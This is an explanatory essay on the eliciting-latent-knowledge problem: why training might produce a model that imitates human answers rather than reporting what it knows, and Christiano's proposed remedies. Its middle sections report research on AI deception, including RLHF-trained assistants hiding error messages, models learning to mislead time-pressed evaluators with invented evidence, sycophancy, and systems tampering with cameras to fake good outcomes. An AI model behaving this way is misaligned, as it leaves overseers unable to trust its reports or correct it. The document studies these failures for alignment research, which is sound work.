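Researchers have since found a good deal of evidence that neural networks favour simple functions in some sense. Many different parameter settings make a network compute the same function, and simple functions have far more such settings than complicated ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews this evidence, including a 2019 analysis by Pérez and colleagues in which a function's probability was exponentially related to its complexity. It also cites a 2024 finding by Teney and colleagues that untrained networks with random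 parameters mostly compute functions of a characteristic and often low complexity.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers chose a network's parameters at random and looked at which Boolean function it computed, that is, which function from a string of yes-or-no values to a single yes or no. The probability of a function f closely tracked 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) measures complexity by how far a standard algorithm can compress the function. How they chose the random parameters made little difference. The simplicity prior has the same form, although a Boolean function is much smaller than a policy for answering questions about Alice.

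Developers routinely penalise large parameters when training a network, which may also favour simpler models. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising parameter size is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which is close to the notion of simplicity behind Christiano's bit counts.

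But training a network is different from sampling one at random. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strongest version of the idea "likely false for real-world neural networks". In that version, training picks a set of parameters with the probability that the prior and the loss together assign to it, so one solution is more likely than another with the same loss only if it fills more of the parameter space. A version of gradient descent with added noise would behave this way in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent has the same problem, and it also departs from these probabilities on small scales.

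Gradient descent tends to learn some kinds of function before others. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which a network's early progress came from learning something like a linear classifier, which separates cases with a single straight cut, and more complex functions came later. In one experiment, the data had one feature that a straight cut could separate and another that required dividing the values into three bands. The network relied more on the simpler feature, although researchers had theoretical reasons to expect it to use both equally. Such biases can make a network generalise worse on harder tasks. They could also favour imitation if a network's predictions of people were easier to read out than its knowledge of events, but this depends on how the particular network represents both, which bit counts do not measure.

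No general theory settles the matter. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether deep learning minimises some notion of complexity and, if so, whether that notion is Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, the size of the parameters or something else. Researchers have characterised the bias precisely only in very specific settings.

The direction of the bias matters more to the reuse argument than its strength. If each extra bit counted only a hundredth as much in training as under the simplicity prior, Christiano's odds in favour of imitation would fall from 2^9,000 to 2^90, still about a billion billion billion to one. But if training followed a measure of complexity under which the translation was simpler than the imitating head, a bias of the same strength would favour the question-answerer just as heavily.

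*Solomonoff induction* explains why a preference for simplicity doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns to answer or to imitate. Every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor has some simplicity bias. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a program that lets one language run code written in the other. This amount is negligible next to a trillion-bit world model, but it could easily exceed the 9,000 bits that separate the two heads.

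The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues cannot supply the missing direction, because it covers only training methods without such a bias. It also assumes that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, and that each question names one of those variables. It therefore leaves out the difficulty of translating between the model's variables and the developers', on which the reuse argument depends.

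### What language pretraining already supplies

In Christiano's example, a network learns about the world from video and sees questions in natural language only when developers train it to answer them. Developers now usually start with a language model, which has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples such as questions with approved answers. Only the changes made during fine-tuning count as new machinery, so the comparison between answering questions and imitating people depends on what the model already learned from the text.

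Pretraining on text should supply much of the translation. Readers of a novel may know that a man is blackmailing Alice while her colleagues think she is paying rent. To predict how the story continues, a model has to connect the word "blackmail" to what is happening and keep this separate from what the colleagues believe. If it does, a question-answering head can reuse that connection, and fine-tuning doesn't have to supply most of the 10,000 bits in Christiano's example.

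But pretraining supplies imitation even more directly. The text came from people, so the model's original output is already a prediction of what a person would write. If it predicted every training answer with complete confidence, the loss would be zero and gradient descent would change nothing. The imitating head in Christiano's example needed 1,000 bits to specify the right place in the world model, but a language model's output is connected to something very similar from the start.

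However, a pretrained model predicts many kinds of writers, including careless ones and liars. Fine-tuning on correct answers has to narrow this range, which it could do by making the model predict a careful expert or by making it answer from its own world model. The expert would know most of what people know but would still miss an effect in the vault's transistors that no human understands. Both changes build on what the model already has, so the original contrast between reusing old machinery and building new machinery no longer clearly separates the policies.

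Researchers have begun to study in general terms which parts of a pretrained network fine-tuning reuses. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports one set of experiments that varies what fraction of the new task's features the old task also used, from none to all, and another on tasks that need entirely new features. In question-answering, both policies may overlap heavily with what pretraining built, which makes it hard to predict which one fine-tuning will produce. A prediction would require knowing how a given network represents facts and people's beliefs about them, and how easily its output can draw on each.

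Pretraining on text helps least with knowledge that nobody has written about. A language model may later learn from video, scientific measurements or trial and error, and form concepts that its training text had no words for. To report this new knowledge, it needs a translation that pretraining did not provide. It can still imitate people without one, by using the detailed model of them it learned from text to predict what they would say. Christiano's original count fits this situation much better than it fits questions about everyday events.

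## How mistakes in the training answers favour imitation

The argument from reuse applies even if every training answer is correct. In practice some answers will be wrong, and the human imitator will then fit the data better than the question-answerer. Suppose the training set includes a recording like Alice's, and a viewer who saw what looked like a rent payment wrote that nobody threatened her. The human imitator predicts that answer, while the question-answerer reports the threat, so training pushes the network away from question-answering.

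*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that a single wrong answer in the training data is enough to teach a model to imitate people instead of telling the truth, because the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" then fits every example and the rule "tell the truth" no longer does. That would follow if training accepted only a perfect fit, but language models assign probabilities to answers, so one error makes a truthful policy less likely without ruling it out.

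### What each error costs

A model that gives a training answer probability p has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits on that example. Suppose the question-answerer starts with a lead of D bits under the prior, and the data contain n wrong answers that the imitator predicts better. Then

log₂ [P(question-answerer | data) / P(human imitator | data)] = D − n · log₂(p_imitator / p_answerer)

where the two p's are the probabilities that the policies give to each wrong answer.

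Suppose the question-answerer starts 1,000 bits ahead, perhaps because developers have found a way to offset the advantage of reuse. To allow for labelling mistakes, the question-answerer gives each wrong answer a probability of 1%, while the imitator gives it nearly 100%. Each error then reduces the question-answerer's lead by log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, so about 150 errors erase it. If one answer in a hundred contains such an error, that takes 15,000 training answers. The actual number is somewhat lower, because the question-answerer also loses about 0.014 bits on every correct answer by reserving 1% for mistakes.

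The prior favours the question-answerer by a fixed amount, but the imitator's advantage in fit grows with the data because it also predicts the mistakes in the human answers. Christiano therefore concluded that, with a large enough dataset, even a small advantage in fit outweighs any prior preference for the question-answerer, however strong.

The better the imitator can predict the error, the larger its advantage. The table uses the same figures for the question-answerer as before, 1% and a lead of 1,000 bits.

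| Probability the imitator gives the wrong answer | Cost to the question-answerer per error | Errors needed to erase the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 6.6 bits | About 150 |
| 50% | 5.6 bits | About 180 |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | About 300 |
| 2% | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 1% | None | No number is enough |

The last row describes random errors. If a labeller means to click "yes" and hits "no", knowing about people doesn't help the imitator predict it. Both policies lose the same 6.6 bits, so the comparison between them doesn't change. Only errors that a model could predict from its knowledge of people favour imitation.

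### Random and systematic errors in experiments

Older experiments on image classifiers show how much this difference matters. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it got 1.01% of the test images wrong. When they changed half of the training labels to other digits at random, the error rate rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%. Even then, the correct digit was the most common label for each digit's images, at 20%, compared with about 9% for each wrong digit.

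Errors do much more harm when they are concentrated among similar examples than when they are spread evenly. According to *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018), networks cope well when 20% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly. When the same number of errors is concentrated among similar images, accuracy drops to 80%, which is about what one would expect from a network that had learned all the wrong labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that networks withstood even structured errors as long as the correct label remained the most likely by at least a small margin. Concentrated errors can remove this margin.

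*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) points out that human labelling mistakes correlate with the text being labelled, so a model can learn them, and robustness to random noise doesn't carry over to them. Researchers now raise the same concern about reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and then supply the training signal for a language model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) assumes that a reward model can learn raters' biases, and adds shifts in the raters' own state as another source of bias.

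The image classifiers had no model of people, so they learned the labellers' mistakes as patterns in the pictures. These experiments show that a network learns predictable errors from its training data, but not that it would do so by simulating the labeller.

### Christiano's remedies

Christiano had no finished proposal for dealing with wrong labels. He thought perfect labels were impossible and aimed for a dataset whose mistakes the model could not recognise as mistakes. He was fairly optimistic because machine learning offers many ways to cope with a few bad labels. But he had thought less about this problem than about the risk that training would fail even on perfect data.

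His idea of correcting only clearly worse answers would also keep some bad labels out of the data. The model would produce two answers, and developers would add the pair to the dataset only when they were confident that one was better. If a labeller couldn't tell whether Alice looked frightened or tired, they would leave the pair out, and training wouldn't penalise the question-answerer. Training would penalise it only when a labeller confidently preferred a worse answer to its good one.

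But a competent blackmailer causes confident mistakes. A viewer who watches Alice go to work and pay her rent has no reason to hesitate before marking "nobody threatened her" as the better answer. Developers could require more confidence, but that would also exclude many difficult questions. Christiano also expected that developers might still need ordinary prediction of human text for pretraining, alongside comparisons.

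He also narrowed the harmful errors down to those where the model has the right answer and can predict the person's wrong one. If a person missed a hidden chair, their label does no harm when the model missed it too. It also does little harm when the model has detected the chair but can't work out why the person would miss it, because the imitator then can't predict the mistake.

This makes the problem smaller, but a better model will detect more hidden chairs and predict more accurately when people will miss them. A dataset that was safe for one model may therefore not be safe for its successor. Imitation also has an advantage when the model is uncertain whether a label is wrong. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that there is a fifth chair behind a sofa, and predicts that people who can't see behind it will answer "four". The question-answerer gives that label a probability of 50%, so its loss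 is one bit, while the imitator's loss is almost zero.

The model might help find the dangerous labels. If it can answer a wide range of questions, developers could ask it why a label might be mistaken. It might mention the message on Alice's phone, and they would only have to recognise this as plausible. But a model could also learn to invent elaborate stories about how people had gone wrong. Christiano accepted that training would not penalise such a model if its stories were plausible enough. He hoped that the prior would favour the question-answerer over such a model, so this remedy depends on first solving the problem of reuse.

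His simplest precaution was to avoid collecting data where a capable adversary is trying to mislead the labellers. A model that has to work today needs only uncorrupted data from before today. He noted that this is an advantage over many other alignment proposals, in which an AI can protect people from manipulation only as long as it predicts that none will occur in the future. The precaution doesn't prevent honest mistakes, however, and developers can't always tell who is misleading whom. A more careful labelling process would catch more errors of both kinds, but a model could learn to predict that process too.

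### When the labeller sees only part of what happened

Developers already train language models on comparisons, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what this procedure rewards when people see only part of what happened.

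Let s be a course of events, o what the person sees of it, and G(s) how good it really is. The person holds a belief B(s | o) about what happened and judges the outcome by its expected value:

V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

The probability of preferring o to o′ is then

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′)))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β measures how consistently the person picks the option that looks better to them. The formula allows for random slips, and with unlimited comparisons developers can average these out. They then recover V up to a constant, which tells them how good events look to the person. If what the person sees depends only on what happened, without any randomness, standard RLHF favours the policy that maximises this appearance.

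Lang and colleagues named two ways in which such a policy can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than a reference policy because it makes people overestimate its results more. In overjustification, it makes people underestimate its results less than the reference policy does, but at the expense of doing worse work. The researchers proved that a policy that looks optimal to people but isn't must do at least one of these things relative to a policy that is optimal but doesn't look it. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

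In one example, an assistant installs graphics software and can send error messages to a place where the user won't see them. When the log contains no message about the installation, the user may suspect a hidden failure or assume that the assistant never tried. If the user's suspicion is weak enough, the assistant learns to hide the errors. In another example, a suspicious user leads the assistant to fill the log with details that the user would prefer not to read, which is called overjustification.

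These are loss-gaming policies, not human imitators. The theorem doesn't directly test Christiano's proposal, because it assumes people compare every pair, even when they are unsure. But it shows that replacing written answers with comparisons isn't enough, so any protection in his proposal has to come from leaving out the pairs people are unsure about.

Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could correct for what people didn't see. In four small simulations where standard RLHF failed, they gave the learning algorithm the person's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The feedback can still be ambiguous. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, developers can learn from comparisons only the average value that the person places on the two cases, not the value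 of each.

The following year, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) developed the correction further. It starts from an early experiment in which people praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that people believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the praise as praise for grasping. Lang and Forré prove conditions under which knowing people's beliefs removes the ambiguity in their feedback, and suggest using a large model to simulate those beliefs. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. It would use a model of people, which also makes imitation possible, to keep people's mistakes from becoming the target of training.

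Concealment alone doesn't show that a policy is gaming its feedback. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proved that even an assistant that shares a person's goals must sometimes take actions that hide information, because its choice of action can communicate something more important.

### Training that made models more convincing

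The theory describes what an ideal learner would do with unlimited data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real models with human evaluators. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

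The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on judgements of this task and once with one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they imitated hurried evaluators by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The table gives results before and after training. A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepted. The table counts these only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

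| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less when defending wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, which the model had never seen. Evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs than before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

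For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded other models for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study is weaker evidence about hidden knowledge. Wen and colleagues did not establish that the models knew their answers were wrong, and a model can get better at defending wrong answers without recognising that they are wrong. They tried a probe that detects deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their models. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits.

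*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with other measures. Feedback training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### Feedback that rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced one predictable error from the labels to the model's behaviour. Raters may reward sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false, because they share the user's mistake or because agreement seems kinder. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

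They proved that, under standard assumptions about how people choose, the learned reward favours agreement when the average log-odds of raters preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one is positive. The reward can therefore favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. If an agreeing answer has a 60% chance of beating each of nine corrections but a 99% chance of losing to a tenth, the log-odds add up to about −0.9, and the reward favours correction on average.

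To see how common the bias is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, so human feedback still favoured the truth in most cases, but the exceptions were systematic. When a model then generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

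Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They have not tested this change in training. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and developers can apply it only where they know the user is wrong. If everyone who watched the footage wrongly believes that Alice is paying her rent, nobody will know to apply the penalty.

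## Imitation by way of predicted observations

Developers could in principle avoid the first two pressures by training on answers without mistakes and starting from a network whose other task never requires it to predict people. Christiano's third pressure would remain, because it comes from a mismatch between world models. The network and the people asking the questions may divide the world into different things.

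People think of a bag as holding solid objects, but a network may represent many small parts that join and separate. It may also classify plants differently from people, who treat "tree" as a basic category. To answer "How many trees are in the garden?", the network has to get from its own representation of the garden to the human one, which it can do in two ways.

### Two routes between world models

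Christiano describes the person's world model with four parts, W = (S, P, Ω, O). S contains every course of events the person can conceive of, and P gives the probability of each, with higher probabilities for those in which cars are on roads and objects roughly obey Newton's laws. Ω contains the possible observations, such as videos, and O gives the observation that each course of events would produce. The network has its own model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), which shares only Ω with the person's model.

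The direct route is a map that takes a course of events in the network's terms and gives the same events in the person's terms. It might group small parts into objects, or sort plants into trees and bushes. Christiano calls it c:

c: S′ → S

A question-answerer works out what is happening in its own terms, applies c, and reads the answer off the result. For a question q and observations ω,

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

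where s′ is a course of events in the network's terms and Answer gives the correct reply once the events are in human terms.

The indirect route goes through the camera. The network predicts the video that the events would produce, then works out which events, in human terms, would best explain that video. Christiano calls this c*:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Here O′(s′) is the predicted video, and the right-hand side is what an ideally careful viewer would conclude from it. A policy that uses c* is therefore a human imitator. It needs the viewer's picture of the world but doesn't need to predict anything else about people, such as what Alice will do tomorrow.

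### A real cat and a hacked camera

The two routes give different results when the video is misleading. In the first row of the table, a cat is in the room. In the second, the room is empty and someone has hacked the camera to show a cat.

| Events in the network's terms | What the camera shows | Result of c | Result of c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL′ | A cat | REAL (a cat is there) | REAL |
| FAKE′ | A cat | FAKE (the camera is hacked) | REAL |

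Strictly speaking, c* gives probabilities. Suppose a viewer believes that one room in ten contains a cat, and that one in a million is empty but has a camera hacked to show a cat. If the video shows a cat, the viewer gives a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.000001), or about 99.999%, that the cat is real. The c* route gives this figure in both rows because the videos are identical.

The viewer knows what a hacked camera is, so the network could describe the second case in human terms. The error arises because the network reduces all its information to a video before it translates.

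*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano on this problem, describes how a network might come to imitate people by predicting what they would observe. People answer questions about a room after seeing footage that the network doesn't receive. To match their answers, the network learns a detailed simulation of the room, but nothing in the simulation corresponds to "cat". The easiest way for the network to find a cat may be to simulate the camera too and apply the procedure people use to recognise cats on video. If the simulated events include a hack that falsifies the footage, the simulated video will be false too.

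### The guarded diamond

The standard example of this problem is the diamond in the vault. Christiano and colleagues imagine a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage.

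Nothing in this search favors keeping the diamond over replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera. Christiano pointed out that the search may even favor tampering, because false footage can show a vault more secure than any real one could be. The developers therefore want a reporter that can answer whether the diamond is still there.

Christiano and colleagues make the two routes precise by assuming that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. If the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with it, the predictor's variables must reflect the tampering somehow. On the direct route, the reporter computes each of the person's variables from the predictor's. On the indirect route, it copies over only what the person would see (the actions and the footage before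 and after them), then infers the rest as the person would.

Christiano first worried that a network would reuse its model of humans. He and his colleagues set that case aside because a reporter that builds its own model of the viewer requires fewer assumptions and could arise in any domain. They also noted that preventing a reporter from reusing a human model would not prevent it from building one.

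### Which route takes fewer bits

Both routes need the network's world model and the human concepts in which people phrase the questions. The direct route also needs c, while the indirect route needs P, the person's expectations about the world, and O, their understanding of what the camera would show. The indirect route is simpler if c takes more bits than P and O together. This can happen even when the network has no model of humans to reuse, because c gets longer as the network's concepts move away from human ones, while P and O stay the same size.

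Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead in the next step. In their example, the network represents every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. People explain these counts with a few kinds of object, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally and one of size 13 that moves in a straight line.

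The direct route has to specify the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The person's rules about how objects behave grow more slowly. A glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, has only five live cells, so c can describe it briefly. An object made of a million cells might take about a million bits to write out, but the rule that it moves diagonally would be no longer than the glider's. This assumes the pattern has no regular structure that would allow a shorter description, and Christiano and colleagues claim only that c could become longer than the person's rules.

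*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* uses a larger grid to show what would go wrong. Each pixel of the person's picture gives the number of live cells in a square ten million cells wide, and a new frame arrives every 100 million steps. The person recognises gliders, unchanging "still life" and unpredictably changing "soup". If some soup regulated itself so that its cell counts stayed constant, it would look exactly like still life in the picture. The direct route would give the answer "soup", while the indirect route would give "still life".

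In the example, the person has built thick walls of still life to protect a glider, whose path will show whether a distant area contains any cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into self-regulating soup and uses the gap to knock the glider off course. A network that uses c* reports throughout that the wall is intact, so the person trusts a false result.

The exercise also makes a stronger claim about complexity than Christiano did. Its argument is that the indirect route adds almost no complexity, because the questions use concepts from the person's world model, so the network must learn that whole model anyway. This seems to overstate what the network must learn. It must learn what people mean by "soup", but if it can compute from the cells what the soup will do, it does not need people's rough rules about how soup behaves.

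Christiano had doubts about his own comparison. Given W′ and c, one can mostly work out W by translating what the network expects into human terms, so a network that also has to predict people could save bits on its human model by learning c. Whether it saves enough depends on whether picking c at random produces plausible human world models more often than picking simple world models directly. Christiano suspected that it doesn't, because people may learn about the world by looking for simple models that predict well, which would already make simplicity a very good guide to W. He called the argument shaky and wanted to check it against specific examples. The Game of Life examples illustrate the two routes, but they don't measure the length of either in a trained network.

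Real mismatches may also look quite different from the one between cells and objects. A network might predict social events from principles that don't involve individual people's beliefs or preferences. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the network's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. It is hard to say how long c would be in such a case.

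### Events that people have no concept for

Even a perfect c loses information. For example, if a network represents bacteria and the person has never heard of them, c discards all the information about where the bacteria are. The person would say only that Alice is sick and that sickness is unpredictable.

Such omissions could be dangerous. Christiano imagined a plan to build tiny machines unlike anything people know about. After translation, people appear to be in control, but computers made from these machines actually determine the future. He originally expected this to be a severe problem, but tentatively concluded that it isn't a fundamental one, because events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand.

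He argues that people don't have to evaluate the whole plan today, because if they stay safe and can think without interference, they will eventually learn about the tiny machines and can then decide what to do. Until then, the machines are a threat only if they harm people or corrupt their thinking, and people have concepts for both. Suppose the machines slightly bias events in people's brains that look random, so that people eventually choose to make as many paperclips as possible. People can't conceive of the machines, but they can understand that supposedly random events all favour paperclips. If the network represents this bias internally, it can report it.

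One objection is that the network may look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades to appear. Christiano replied that a network that is causing the harm, or could prevent it, must do some reasoning about the long term, which developers can ask about. If computers made from the tiny machines do this reasoning instead, the network must either simulate them or reason about why they act as they do. He accepted that this knowledge might be hard to extract, but thought mismatched concepts would have little to do with the difficulty. His conclusion also assumes that people have AI that can compete with whatever is causing the harm.

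Christiano and colleagues use two questions to show what they would require of a reporter. Alice asks Bob to pick a number from one to ten, and tiny machines in his brain make him say seven. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as an explanation, because people have no better account of how someone picks a random number. Then Alice asks Bob for the capital of France. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts and makes him say "Paris", it would be plainly wrong to report that he said it because he learned it at school.

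Accepting "chance" in the first case is a problem because a reporter held to this standard need not distinguish chance from a plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advert, chosen so that five years later they devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong to them at any point. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with versions of them who saw other adverts. Almost all of those versions would dislike the paperclip plan, which is a reason to distrust the one who likes it.

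The comparison can also mislead. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, madness is the typical outcome and the sane version is the exception. One proposed fix is to give extra weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. Its proponents consider the idea plausible but far from worked out, so Christiano's argument remains weaker against subtle influence than against obvious harm.

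### Continuity between neighbouring situations

Christiano considered several ways to make training favour c over c*. One relies on the fact that c* treats similar situations very differently. FAKE′ is close to situations in which the hack is slightly worse and a viewer would notice it. The direct route maps all of these situations to a hacked camera, while the indirect route maps FAKE′ to a real cat and only its neighbours to a hacked camera.

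The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest held in early 2022, gives a version with the diamond. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. On the tenth, it goes up between two frames. A question-answerer gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. A human imitator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts but safe in the tenth. Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that developers penalise a reporter for such jumps.

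A small change is hard to define. Similar internal activity in a predictor can represent very different events, which is a problem for the obvious approach of comparing situations in which that activity is nearly the same. If a predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. A question-answerer should then change its answer abruptly, but the penalty would count against it for doing so. The world can also be discontinuous, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum sends it somewhere very different a few seconds later.

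Christiano also considered using changes that people can describe in words, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. Let t be the change, f′ its effect in the network's model and f its effect in the person's. Translating after the change should give the same result as translating before it:

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

To use this condition, developers need to know f′, the effect of "turn the camera" on the network's internal state. Christiano found this very hard to learn without relying on c*, which he was trying to avoid.

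A similar condition in the Game of Life exercise uses the passage of time. Translating a situation and then applying the person's rules should give the same result as applying the network's own rules and then translating. But a map that sends every situation to an empty grid also passes, because an empty grid stays empty. Penalising uncertain predictions would also push the map towards predictable parts of the person's world. The map might even represent the whole world as a calculation on a computer built inside the person's model, which would satisfy the condition but not show where the soup is.

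### Richer observations

Another approach is to make the indirect route harder. A policy that uses c* has to predict all the observations available to the people who write the training answers. If AI assistants gathered those observations in sufficiently complicated ways, predicting them might take more bits or computation than applying c.

Christiano saw several difficulties with this. If an assistant collects information with tiny machines, people need to know how the machines' readings relate to the real situation, so they again depend on answers they can't check. Information gathering also might not become much more complicated as assistants improve. Even a very capable assistant might only install more and smaller cameras, which the network could summarise with a simple rule. He guessed that the approach would either succeed completely, because nobody could fool the sensors, or give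 the question-answerer only a modest advantage.

Christiano and colleagues still think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI can defeat them. Christiano also thought it would be strange if people had to build physical instruments to get information that the network already contained.

### A translation that people can read

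The direct route ends in concepts that people understand, so Christiano hoped people might be able to read at least part of c. Developers could write some of the translation in a form that people can inspect and leave the rest to a neural network. People could then use their own judgement to help choose between translations, instead of leaving the choice to the simplicity prior.

He had two other ideas about how to represent c. One was to translate from the network's model to the underlying reality that both world models describe, and then to the person's model, without passing through a video. The other was for developers to make the network specify c before it has specified P, O or O′. The indirect route is defined in terms of these, so c might be the simpler choice at that stage.

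Christiano also wondered whether the network should use c at all. Suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, and someone asks whether she is sick. The map c may have to round this to "sick" or "not sick", though explaining the complication would be better. He didn't think safety required such explanations, but the example made him less sure that c was the right thing to learn.

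He could not turn any of these ideas about representing c into an algorithm. He suspected that the same ideas would eventually solve both this problem and the problem of human-model reuse, but the algorithm he had proposed for reuse did not seem to work here.

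## Making the translation pay for itself

Christiano's algorithm for the reuse problem changes the order in which a network acquires its parts. He wanted to write the translation first and then use it to narrow down the human model, so that the network doesn't have to encode language twice. If the translation saves as many bits as it takes to specify, the imitator loses its advantage.

### Two heads and two stages

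The algorithm gives one network two heads for answering questions. One translates from the world model, and the other looks up what a labeller would write. Developers also need a trusted dataset of questions where they believe a person's answer is correct.

The algorithm then imagines someone choosing the network's parameters at random in two stages:

1. Choose both heads and part of the world model, but none of the facts about how people answer questions.
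2. Choose the rest of the world model, including those facts. If the heads disagree on the trusted dataset, discard this second choice and make another, until they agree.

Training looks for the parameters most likely to have produced the training answers under this procedure.

Suppose a trusted example shows Alice taking the train home. The translating head answers that she took the train. The imitating head gives the same answer only if the simulated labeller knows what "train" means. If the human model simulates labellers who call buses trains, the heads will disagree on some question, and the second stage will discard that human model.

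A small example shows how this helps the translation. Suppose the first stage produces two imitating heads with probability 1/10, and one translating and one imitating head with probability 1/1,000. In either case, a single draw in the second stage gives the correct human model with probability 1/500. Two imitating heads always agree, so the second stage keeps its first draw, and the probability of getting this pair with the correct human model is 1/10 × 1/500, or 1/5,000. A translating head and an imitating head agree for only one human model in 100, so the second stage redraws until it finds one of these, which raises the chance of the correct human model from 1/500 to 1/5. The probability of getting this pair with the correct human model is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/5, also 1/5,000.

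The mixed pair started out 100 times less likely and has caught up completely. In general, if a is the first-stage choice, b the second-stage choice and G the condition that the heads agree, a pair that meets the condition has probability

p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

A pair gains more by meeting the condition when the condition is harder to meet by chance. This works only because the procedure keeps the first choice while it repeats the second. If it discarded both choices whenever the heads disagreed, two imitating heads would still be 100 times as likely.

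### The count with agreement

If the world model is N bits long, then with Christiano's invented figures the imitator ordinarily takes N + 1,000 bits and the question-answerer takes N + 10,000.

In the two-stage procedure, the first stage specifies half the world model and both heads, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. Without the agreement condition, the second stage would take another N/2 bits, and the total of N + 11,000 would be more than either ordinary model needs. But the condition reduces the total, because the network doesn't have to specify anything about people that agreement already guarantees. If a fraction 2^(−k) of the possible completions make the heads agree, the condition saves k bits.

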